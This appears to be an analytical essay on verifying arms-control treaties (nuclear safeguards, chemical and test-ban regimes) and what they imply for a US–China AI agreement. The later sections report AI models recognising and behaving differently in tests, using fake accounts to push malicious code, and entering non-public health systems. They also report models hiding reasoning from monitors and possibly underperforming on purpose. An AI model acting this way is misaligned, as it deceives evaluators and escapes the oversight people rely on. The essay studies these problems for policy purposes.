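A plant might start the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receive 800, ship 790 and finish with 508. The missing 2 kilograms might be stuck in the pipes, reflect a measurement error, or have been diverted to a weapons laboratory. The larger the plant, the harder it is to tell. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1 per cent, a loss of 80 kilograms could fall within the margin of error. The IAEA therefore also relies on cameras and seals, which can show whether someone has moved material or opened a container even if the weights are inconclusive.

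The agency judges such losses against the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, so the 80 kilograms would be ten significant quantities. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms; the IAEA's figure is higher partly because it allows for losses in manufacture. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary also estimates how long a state would take to turn each kind of material into metal weapon components. The last column of the table gives the agency's traditional timeliness goals, the time within which it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity. These goals determine how often inspectors visit, as explained by NPEC, an American research group on nuclear proliferation.

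| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

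For material close to weapons use, the IAEA's goal for how soon to detect a diversion is longer than the time needed to convert the material into weapon components. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the components before the next monthly visit. The conversion times assume that the state has built and tested everything it needs in advance, and they leave out transport and final assembly. Even so, any response would have to come very quickly. The probability of detection can also be modest. In one example from the IAEA's glossary, an inspection of fresh reactor fuel has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a gross defect. The IAEA increasingly sets its targets for each state according to how that state could obtain a weapon.

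A state can reject individual IAEA inspectors, and under a comprehensive agreement routine inspections are limited to agreed points in declared facilities. States can also sign an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and access to more places and so can support a stronger conclusion. For 2024 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force. For 61 others it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether their declarations were complete.

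The director general reports the inspectors' findings to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement and can report it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. In Iran's case this took years. The IAEA reported that inspectors visited three undeclared places in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at each. The agency spent the following years asking Iran to explain them. In November 2024 the Board asked for a full assessment, which the director general delivered the following spring in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. That September, Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in an earlier Security Council resolution to restore UN sanctions.

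Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites there on 22 June. By the end of the month, the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors (IAEA, 2026). Some returned, but a new conflict stopped all their work in the country in February 2026. In June 2026, the director general told the Board that inspectors had just visited the Bushehr power station but no other declared facility in the reporting period (IAEA, 2026). In a confidential report quoted in the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*, the IAEA said it could provide no information on the "size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. The stockpile had included about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which contain some 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

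### Checking private industry: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons for every member, including the great powers. Members had to declare their stockpiles and destroy them while OPCW inspectors watched. Checking the chemical industry is harder because it handles dangerous chemicals for ordinary reasons. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

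Companies are not parties to the convention, so each member state has to pass laws that oblige them to report to a national authority, which sends the figures to the OPCW. How much a company must disclose depends on the chemical. Schedule 1, the most tightly restricted, lists nerve agents and other substances with few peaceful uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, such as phosgene. A plant must declare its production if it makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year, and sites that make more than 200 tonnes are open to inspection at five days' notice. Inspectors check that the plant matches its declaration and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there.

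The state escorts the inspectors and has to answer to the other members if a company lies or refuses to let the inspectors in. The state can also make a false declaration unknowingly, because it relies on what companies report.

Routine inspections under the convention go to declared sites, but any member can demand a challenge inspection at any place in another member state, declared or not. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accused state has no right to refuse. It can delay the inspectors' entry for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, but they can monitor traffic leaving the site while they wait. It may also negotiate what they see inside, under the rules of managed access. The accuser may ask to send an observer,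 but the inspectors work for the OPCW, and the Executive Council considers their report.

In the convention's first 25 years, no state requested a challenge inspection. One reason may be that if inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks malicious or badly informed and risks a retaliatory request. The accuser may also have to reveal how it came to suspect the site. The procedure could still deter cheating without being used, but states have less reason to fear it after decades of disuse. When evidence emerged that Syria had used chemical weapons, members turned to fact-finding missions and a special investigation team. In 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation.

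### Shared sensors, separate judgements: the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires unusually little of the prover, because a nuclear explosion produces signals that travel far beyond the country that sets it off. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world. Seismometers detect shaking in the ground, underwater microphones record sound in the oceans, infrasound detectors record very low sounds in the air, and other stations collect radioactive particles and gases. Sixteen laboratories analyse samples. States have few activities to declare, though the treaty provides for voluntary reports of very large chemical explosions so that other states don't mistake them for nuclear tests.

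The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which locates events, filters out many that look natural, and distributes both the raw data and its analysis to members. The treaty leaves it to the members, not the centre, to judge whether a state has carried out a nuclear test. Countries with their own seismologists can redo the analysis, and those without them still get far more information than they could collect themselves. This arrangement also means that the technical staff don't have to accuse a government that helps to pay for them. But members can disagree about identical data, and nobody has the authority to settle the matter.

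States own and operate the stations on their territory, so the prover may be running the instrument that would expose it. Data from the stations is digitally signed so that the centre can detect alterations, but signatures can't prevent a station from going silent. In August 2019, days after an explosion at a Russian missile test site released radiation, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting. But neighbouring countries have stations too, and a state that switched off its own would draw attention. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

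Sensors are less conclusive about very small explosions, and seismic waves alone may not distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. If the treaty entered into force, a member state could request an on-site inspection of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, but 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members would have to approve it. A chemical challenge inspection is easier to start, because it goes ahead unless a large majority objects. The test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several have not, including the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A preparatory commission runs the sensor network in the meantime.

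### No verifier: the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but created no inspectorate. Members consult one another if a problem arises, and a member that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, which may investigate. When the treaty was negotiated, the great powers doubted the military value of these weapons, and verification was also technically difficult. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Biology also has no equivalent of the significant quantity used in nuclear safeguards, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a sample so small that no accountant would notice it was gone.

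The Soviet Union, one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositaries, ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had violated the convention. Members then spent years negotiating a protocol with declarations, visits to laboratories and an organisation to run them. The United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat, yet would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence research. Supporters replied that visits would at least help deter cheating by making it riskier and more expensive.

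When a treaty has no standing verifier, a government takes its accusation straight to a political body. In 2022 Russia alleged that the United States was running a military biological programme in Ukraine. No inspectorate had its own evidence to support or refute the allegation, and Russia asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. Only Russia and China voted in favour; the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

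### Safeguards, arms control and what gives a verifier leverage

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) distinguishes two main forms of nuclear verification and complains that AI writers often conflate them. Non-proliferation safeguards examine activity within a state to determine whether its civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. Arms control verification takes place between states and lets the parties decide whether each is keeping to agreed limits. Its methods range from the intrusive inspections of the INF Treaty to the remote sensors of the test ban.

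The distinction affects what the prover must claim. A state under safeguards claims that none of its nuclear material is going into weapons, and it must declare all of that material. A party to New START openly had over a thousand warheads and claimed only that it had no more than 1,550. Safeguards are also unequal, because the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian facilities to offer for inspection. A proposal for an "IAEA for AI" may therefore borrow a system that the strongest states accepted for others without fully submitting to it themselves. Panda and McKeon's division is most convincing in the nuclear field, though. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines the two, since the international agency that oversaw the destruction of the great powers' weapons also inspects their civilian industry.

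Reciprocity gives each state leverage over the other. A government that obstructs inspectors can expect the same treatment for its own, without any court ruling or vote. The threat works only as long as both states value what they receive, and other countries have no part in the process. The parties' equality also does not extend to their means of checking compliance. A rich state with many satellites can make up for some of the access it loses, but a poorer one has to rely more on inspections.

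An agency gives small states inspectors they could not afford alone and, through its governing bodies, a vote on what to do with the results. It also lets a state show all members at once, instead of only a rival, that it is complying. But if a state refuses access, an agency cannot retaliate by barring that state's inspectors from its own weapons sites, because it has none. When North Korea refused the IAEA access to two suspected waste sites in 1993, the agency's Board could only report the refusal to the Security Council. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

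Argentina and Brazil combine the two arrangements. They inspect each other's nuclear facilities through a joint agency, ABACC, and also accept IAEA safeguards, as Hiroshima for Peace describes. Each of the former rivals can see the other's facilities directly, while the rest of the world can rely on the IAEA, which belongs to neither. Panda and McKeon argue that technology has limited nuclear verification, but that the main obstacles have been political, both at home and between states. ABACC's history supports their argument. The two governments set it up in 1991, after civilian rule had returned to both countries, using accounting methods and seals that had been available for years.

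## Who would prove and who would verify in an AI agreement

Under the missile treaties, the government that made the promises also owned the weapons. But private companies own most of the models and computers that an AI agreement would cover. A government would therefore have to rely on company records to make claims about computers it does not run. The company would have to show its government what it had done, and the government would then have to show other states.

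The Chemical Weapons Convention already relies on such a chain, but governments are less likely to regard a plastics factory as a strategic asset than an AI developer. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their technological lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that relies on its companies for defence has a reason to protect them from inspectors.

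### From the company to other states

The company has the evidence, since its engineers know what ran on the chips, its logs record much of it, and its accounts show what it paid for. It may also have a motive to declare too little, because a cap on training could keep it from building a product. It could split a large run among subsidiaries, label part of it as routine research, or rent foreign chips through a reseller. Its government would then pass on the false figure in good faith.

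Sometimes a company does not know what its own model has done. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service that were not open to the public. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the company reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. A company can report only what its own monitoring detects, so a regulator that relies on those reports will miss the same things the company does.

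The government adds powers of compulsion that a foreign inspector lacks. It can search premises, question employees under oath and prosecute people who lie. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) sketches a US–Chinese pact in which national law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. Only the government can make such laws or promise other states that inspectors may enter the country.

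A state can also shield a national champion without lying. It can give the regulator too few engineers, accept a weak explanation, or refuse an inspection to protect trade secrets. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish these actions from ordinary bureaucratic weakness. If a violation comes to light, the company can say that it followed the regulator's guidance, and the regulator can say that the company misled it.

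The wording of the obligation can remove that excuse. Under the general law of state responsibility, a government is not automatically responsible for what private companies do, but it is responsible for keeping its own promises. If a state promises that no company under its jurisdiction will train above a cap, any run above the cap breaks the promise, even if the government didn't know about it. If the state promises only to take reasonable steps to prevent such runs, the verifier must also show that the government was negligent, which requires evidence from inside a ministry. The strict promise is easier to verify, but it puts an honest government in breach when a company hides a run above the cap from it. States would probably accept the strict promise only if they could report and correct a company's violation without being treated as cheats.

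A secret state project involves no company. An army that trains a model in its own building has no cloud bill, no investors and probably no civilian regulator with clearance to enter. The records law in Daley's sketch would help only if it also covered clusters the state runs for itself. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes, and that future treaties might have to govern even those uses in detail. The verifier would have to start with its own intelligence gathering and with the supply of chips, which the army must still get from somewhere.

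Although companies are secretive, many outsiders might notice signs of a violation, including former employees, landlords, lenders, electricity suppliers and customers. Moving a project from a company into a government ministry would remove many of these potential witnesses. An agreement that monitored companies closely and state laboratories loosely would give governments a reason to make that move.

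### One training run, four states

More states are involved when the work crosses borders. Suppose a company based in state A trains a large model in a data centre in state B, owned by a local firm, on chips designed by a firm in state C. A and its rival, state D, have agreed that their companies will declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. A is the prover and D the verifier, but the data centre is in B, which, like C, has not signed the agreement.

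| Job | Who would do it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the training run | The company tells A's regulator, and A tells D | A's law may cover only runs on A's territory |
| Declare the chips | The owner of the data centre tells A how many chips the company rents, and A tells D | The owner need not tell A anything unless its contract or B's law requires it |
| Let inspectors into the building | B and the owner of the data centre | A cannot promise D access to another country's territory |
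| Hand over the training records | The company, on A's orders | The records may be on machines in B, under B's secrecy laws |
| Vouch for the chips and any meters in them | The designer in C | C may forbid it to reveal the design, or D may think C favours A |
| Judge compliance | D | D may have seen only what the others let it see |
| Answer for a violation | The company answers to A, and A answers to D | B has broken no promise, so D has no claim against it |

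A could make up for its lack of authority in B by forbidding its companies to train in any country that refuses D's inspectors. A more direct solution is an agreement with the host country, as the United States did under the INF Treaty. The treaty covered American missile sites in five Western European countries, and in December 1987 the United States signed a separate agreement with all five to let Soviet inspectors enter the sites. The Soviet Union made similar arrangements for its sites in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. But those host states were all allies of a treaty party, whereas a country that rents out data centres may be allied to neither rival and may earn money from both.

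The pact must also settle which state declares the run. If B later joined, A and B might both count it, or each might leave it to the other. Counting by territory suits inspectors, because the state that declares the chips can also let them in, while counting by nationality covers companies that go abroad to escape the rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses both principles, requiring members to outlaw forbidden activities on their territory and to apply their criminal law to their nationals anywhere in the world. But the clause on nationals abroad refers only to natural persons. An AI agreement would have to extend it to companies and decide what happens when a company moves its headquarters.

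In practice, one state can hold several of these roles. Chinese companies and institutions can rent computing power in data centres outside China. On 16 November 2026, according to AsiaOne, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in such data centres. If China and the United States had a pact and a Chinese company rented American chips abroad, China would be state A and the United States would be both C and D. The verifier would then control the supply of chips, and the prover might fear that a meter inside an American chip gave Washington more information than the pact allowed. If an American company trained models abroad on the same chips, the United States would be both A and C, and China, as the verifier, might fear that the meter gave it too little information.

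Tighter export controls may make the verifier's work harder in one respect. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could get with a licence, because China was trying to build its own supply. If Chinese developers start training at home on Chinese chips, the United States would lose B and C, the foreign data-centre owners and American chip companies, as sources of information.

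### Checking the company or checking its regulator

D can verify A's compliance directly, by examining the data centre and its records, or indirectly, by checking whether A's own regulator examines them properly. To verify indirectly, D would read A's laws, check whether the regulator has enough engineers, and read some of its case files. Harack and colleagues treat the choice between direct and indirect verification as part of deciding what kind of institution should oversee verification.

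Aviation works largely this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how governments oversee their airlines and does not inspect the airlines itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration also rates foreign regulators, and a country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States while its regulator has a failing grade. Auditing regulators takes far fewer foreign inspectors than checking every aircraft would. A similar AI regime would also keep the rival's officials away from the company's secrets.

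Aviation regulators nearly all want the same thing, because no government gains when its airliners crash, but a government might gain a great deal from a forbidden training run. Suppose A's regulator discovers 80 per cent of the forbidden runs by companies, and A passes on half of what the regulator finds. D then learns of 40 per cent of them. If D can also inspect directly, and has an independent 30 per cent chance of finding any given run, it learns of 58 per cent. If A's government ordered the run itself, the regulator will report nothing, and D has only its own 30 per cent chance of finding it. Indirect verification is therefore most useful against companies whose government wants to catch them.

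An agreement can combine the two, much as the IAEA checks a state's own nuclear accounts against its inspectors' measurements. A's regulator could examine every declared run, and D could repeat a small random sample of those examinations. A regulator that had approved false declarations would then risk being caught, while D's inspectors would see only a small part of the industry's work.

Private auditors could do some of the checking. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI can take forms that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. An auditor could bring engineers whom a regulator cannot afford. It would also be another party between the company and the foreign verifier, and how it was appointed would matter as much as its skill. An auditor chosen and paid by the company has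 a reason to be lenient. D would trust an auditor more if D had a say in choosing it, but the company would then have more reason to withhold information from it.

### Candidates for the job of verifier

The state that a violation would hurt has the strongest motive to find it. If the United States and China checked each other, as Washington and Moscow did, neither would need a new organisation or anyone else's vote. Each would be the verifier in the other's data centres and the prover in its own, so if one side obstructed checks, the other could do the same.

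But a rival also has the strongest motive to steal what it sees. Soviet and American inspectors counted missiles of kinds that both countries already knew how to build, whereas Chinese inspectors in an American data centre might work among chips more advanced than any China can legally buy. The United States is unlikely to let Chinese engineers take apart a chip that it bans from sale to China. Swapping roles also doesn't cover data centres in third countries, where neither rival is the host. Other governments might suffer just as much from a dangerous model, but they would have to rely on what one rival or the other told them.

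In Daley's reference case, a technical secretariat governed jointly by the United States and China would check compliance. Both countries would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a specified amount of computation on covered chips, but they would not have to limit the size of their runs. The secretariat would receive narrowly defined records or reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If something suggested a violation, the secretariat would ask for managed access. The two governments would have agreed beforehand what counted as a significant breach and what would follow from it.

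With a joint secretariat, neither government would have to give its companies' records directly to the other. Officials from both would see the same evidence, so a dispute could at least begin from shared facts. The weak point is that the two governments share control of the secretariat. If it needs both governments' consent to request access, the suspect can veto the request, but if one government's consent is enough, that government can use requests to harass the other or to spy. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this with a vote of its 41-member council, but two members who disagree cannot produce a majority. A yearly quota of requests that neither side may refuse would avoid the veto and limit the harassment, much as New START fixed the number of inspections.

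Daley does not offer his case as a blueprint, and he notes that a real regime would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services. He also assumes that both rivals want early warning more than they want surprise. That assumption is plausible if each expects the other to keep up. A government that expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly would have little reason to announce its plans, however the secretariat was designed.

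An international agency could include those other host states. In the four-state case, B and C would be members with duties of their own, so the owner of the data centre and the designer of the chips would have to cooperate. As with nuclear safeguards, one inspection could serve every member. But with more members, more governments might learn a company's secrets, and many of them would have no comparable secrets at risk. Boards are also slow. Iran's case at the IAEA took years, whereas a large training run may take months.

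The more immediate obstacle is political. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that President Trump spoke against global AI regulation at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November. An agency that depended on American consent could not start work under that policy. It might find it easier to begin with machines its members owned jointly. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify agreements to pool AI resources for a common goal, because members of joint institutions usually get enough information to see that nobody is misusing the pooled resources. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community as a precedent that touched core national interests. But members would learn little from a shared project about what the others did elsewhere.

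The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests in *AI needs trust* (2026) that countries without frontier laboratories should help to verify. A country with such laboratories might be lenient with its own, or use an inspection to learn a competitor's methods. Australia has no frontier laboratory to favour and no advanced programme that could use the secrets. It also has experience hosting treaty sensors, with 21 of the test ban's monitoring facilities, the third-highest number of any country. The article proposes a national research programme and voluntary pilots in working data centres, where researchers could test instruments such as power monitors.

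The Lowy article concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see Australia as neutral because of its alliance with the United States, and so recommends it as a contributor to a multilateral body. Australia also has 160 data centres and another 90 in development, so it could easily end up in the position of state B, with foreign customers to keep happy. A country without frontier laboratories may also lack the people best able to spot a hidden training run, because most of them work in such laboratories. It could hire them, but would then need rules on where they had worked and where they could go next.

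National AI safety institutes already employ some of these specialists. Australia's institute, which the government announced in December 2025 with A$29.9 million over four years, has access to Anthropic through a memorandum of understanding. The memorandum commits the company to joint safety evaluations with the institute, alongside institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. But according to the Lowy article, the Australian institute is an advisory body with no explicit mandate to verify anything, and it has no connection to the Canberra office that handles nuclear and chemical verification.

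An institute would also belong to one of the governments concerned. If the American institute certified an American company's tests, China would be relying on an agency of the prover. Institutes could still help at the start of the chain by examining companies for their own governments, using test methods that other countries' institutes had agreed to. Two institutes that repeated each other's tests would give more assurance than either could alone. But they might both belong to allied countries, and a company that works with them voluntarily can stop.

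For a pact between the United States and China, a joint secretariat seems the most promising of these bodies, because it would expose less to the rival than direct inspections and would not require worldwide agreement. It could let each government decide for itself whether the other was complying, as New START did. Engineers from countries outside the rivalry could inspect data centres in third states. Each rival would still need its own intelligence, the only source of evidence that does not come through the prover.

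### The US–Chinese talks of 2026

The two governments have not yet taken up most of these questions. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argued that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That would benefit the United States even without an agreement, though China would presumably learn something in return.

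On 20 September Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). President Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The visit ended with no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*), but the two sides did agree on a dialogue about risks and benefits and on a channel for incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

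ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes small differences between the U.S. and Chinese public texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange would take place "by November". The Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" and put the next exchange "in November". Both texts refer to a "next" exchange because one had already taken place. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry counted the trade consultations just before the summit as the first dialogue on AI. The different names matter little for talks, but in a treaty they would leave it unclear which systems each side had to declare.

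On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman referred the question to the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). On 10 November Bessent gave the American agenda, which EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) summarises as assessing advanced models before deployment and maintaining human oversight. China's public summary listed neither topic. By 17 November the two governments still had not announced a date.

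Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but does not mention the dialogue. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's account does not mention this agreement. Even if both governments understood it the same way, neither could easily check the other's compliance, because a missile looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved its launch.

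On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the meeting as due that month in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin commentary on what the dialogue should discuss next. It is unclear whether the meeting took place in the remaining six days, and neither government appears to have announced a result. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Why a warning is not a proof

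The incident channel is the most concrete result of these talks, and it would give each government the new role of warning the other if one of its own models caused a serious incident. According to the EconoTimes article of 17 November, public statements do not settle who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert.

A prover claims that it has kept a rule and offers evidence, whereas the sender of a warning usually reports that something has gone wrong. The receiver has little reason to suspect that the incident is invented, and its main task is to protect itself, which doesn't require judging the sender's compliance. The parties to New START also sent each other notifications, but many of these updated earlier declarations about weapons and bases, which inspectors could go and check. The receiver of an AI warning would have no earlier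 declaration to compare it with and no right to examine the machines.

The receiver learns even less from silence. It may mean that there was no incident, that the company did not notice one, or that the company or the government kept quiet. Suppose serious incidents happen in one month out of five. If the other state reports nine out of ten, the chance that an incident occurred in a month without a warning is about 2 per cent. If that state never reports any, the chance is 20 per cent. The receiver sees the same silence in both cases, so it cannot tell from the channel which kind of state it is dealing with.

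If an American model broke into a Chinese network, Washington might use the channel to say that it was an accident. Washington would then be making a claim about its own conduct that Beijing had good reason to doubt, which would return the two governments to the roles of prover and verifier. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. To be believed, Washington would probably have to show logs from the company that ran the model. The channel's public terms don't require Washington to share those logs or the company to keep them.

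Some Chinese commentators have asked for more than a hotline. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), an early October post by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, urged China and the United States to decide which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and how to deal with a side that fails to report. Under such rules, a government that learned of an incident from its own intelligence or from the victims could show that a report was late or missing. It would then be acting as a verifier, but only for the incidents it heard about.

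Abiri instead proposes that the next subject be what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because a warning helps only after something has gone wrong. That would require a prover in the full sense, because the developer would have to show its government that it had complied, and its government would have to convince the other government.

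## What the prover knows and the verifier does not, and the problem of proving a negative

A government can find out a great deal about its own companies' chips and models, while a rival sees only part of this. But the verifier also keeps secrets, and even the company that trained a model may not know some facts about it. Inspectors can help a verifier learn what the prover knows, but they cannot get information from the prover that nobody has.

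### What each side keeps to itself

The prover knows where its data centres are, what its chips have computed and what it plans to do next. It can open its sites and records to others, but its intentions are harder to show because they leave few traces and can change. A state that trains a model to find software flaws can use it to repair its own networks or break into someone else's. Under a cap on training compute, the verifier doesn't need to judge intent, because a run above the cap breaks the rule whatever its purpose.

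The verifier knows what it has learned from satellites, informants and intercepted messages, and has some idea of how much these sources miss, but the prover has to guess. A verifier can exploit this by not revealing some of the sites it has discovered and seeing whether the prover declares them. If the verifier has an independent 30 per cent chance of knowing about any given site, a state that leaves three sites out of its declaration has a 66 per cent chance of omitting at least one that the verifier already knows about.

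When inspectors use such knowledge to ask about a particular warehouse, the prover learns that someone noticed it and may work out how. If the verifier keeps its evidence secret instead, it will have a harder time convincing other governments, and nobody outside can correct the evidence if it is wrong.

### What nobody knows about a model

A developer has all of a model's weights but cannot tell from them what the model will do. It has to run tests, and users often discover abilities that the testers missed. Developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute.

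Testing works best if a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, but recent models often suspect that they are in a test. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of episodes in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. The problem would affect both sides of a US–Chinese agreement, because the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests, according to findings by the firm Neo Research reported in Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

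A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic tried to measure how often the suspicion mattered by examining the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. It found that awareness of being in a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 32 per cent for the earlier Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

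Even the people who run the tests can disagree about why a model behaved well. During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this was because of better training or because the models had realised they were being tested.

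The effect on a test result could be large. In the worst case, a model might help with a forbidden task in 10 per cent of real requests but never when it classifies a request as a test. If it classified 96 per cent of trials as tests, it would behave as it does in real use in only about 40 of 1,000 trials, and break the rule in about four of those. The testers would measure a rate of 0.4 per cent, a twenty-fifth of the true one. The published results don't show that any current model behaves this way, but they don't rule it out.

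Reading the model's written reasoning can reveal what its behaviour does not, but this too is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they learned they were being monitored. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can also solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, up from about six minutes for models the institute had tested before. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical study behind the institute's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let humans monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

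An agreement about how models behave is therefore hard to verify even between honest governments. Suppose a state promises that no model released by its companies will help anyone plan a biological attack. The state can hand over genuine test results, and the verifier can use a hash commitment to confirm that the company deployed the model it tested. The state and the verifier can still both be wrong about what the model will do. If the model later gives such help, the verifier will struggle to tell whether the state lied or made an honest mistake.

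States could more easily verify promises about what developers do. A developer knows whether it ran an agreed set of tests, reported the results, recorded incidents and withdrew a model that failed. These rules guarantee less, because a company can follow every step and still release something dangerous. But the prover would at least know if it had broken them, and the verifier could find out.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

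One success is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, but repeated failures don't show that it lacks one, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or the model may have deliberately done badly. Harack and colleagues find the same asymmetry throughout verification. A state can prove that it has an important AI capability by demonstrating it, just as the established way to prove that one has nuclear weapons is to detonate one. A state that lacks the capability has no equivalent demonstration. It can show what a particular research team has been doing, but it can hardly show that no other team exists. It can also show its laws and prosecutions, but not that no secret order overrides them.

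The verifier in the graph proof has both graphs in front of it, but a treaty verifier has to start from the prover's declaration, which makes a limited number of definite claims. The declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything it should. If a state with 40 data centres accurately described every chip in 39 of them and omitted the other, its declaration would be correct but incomplete.

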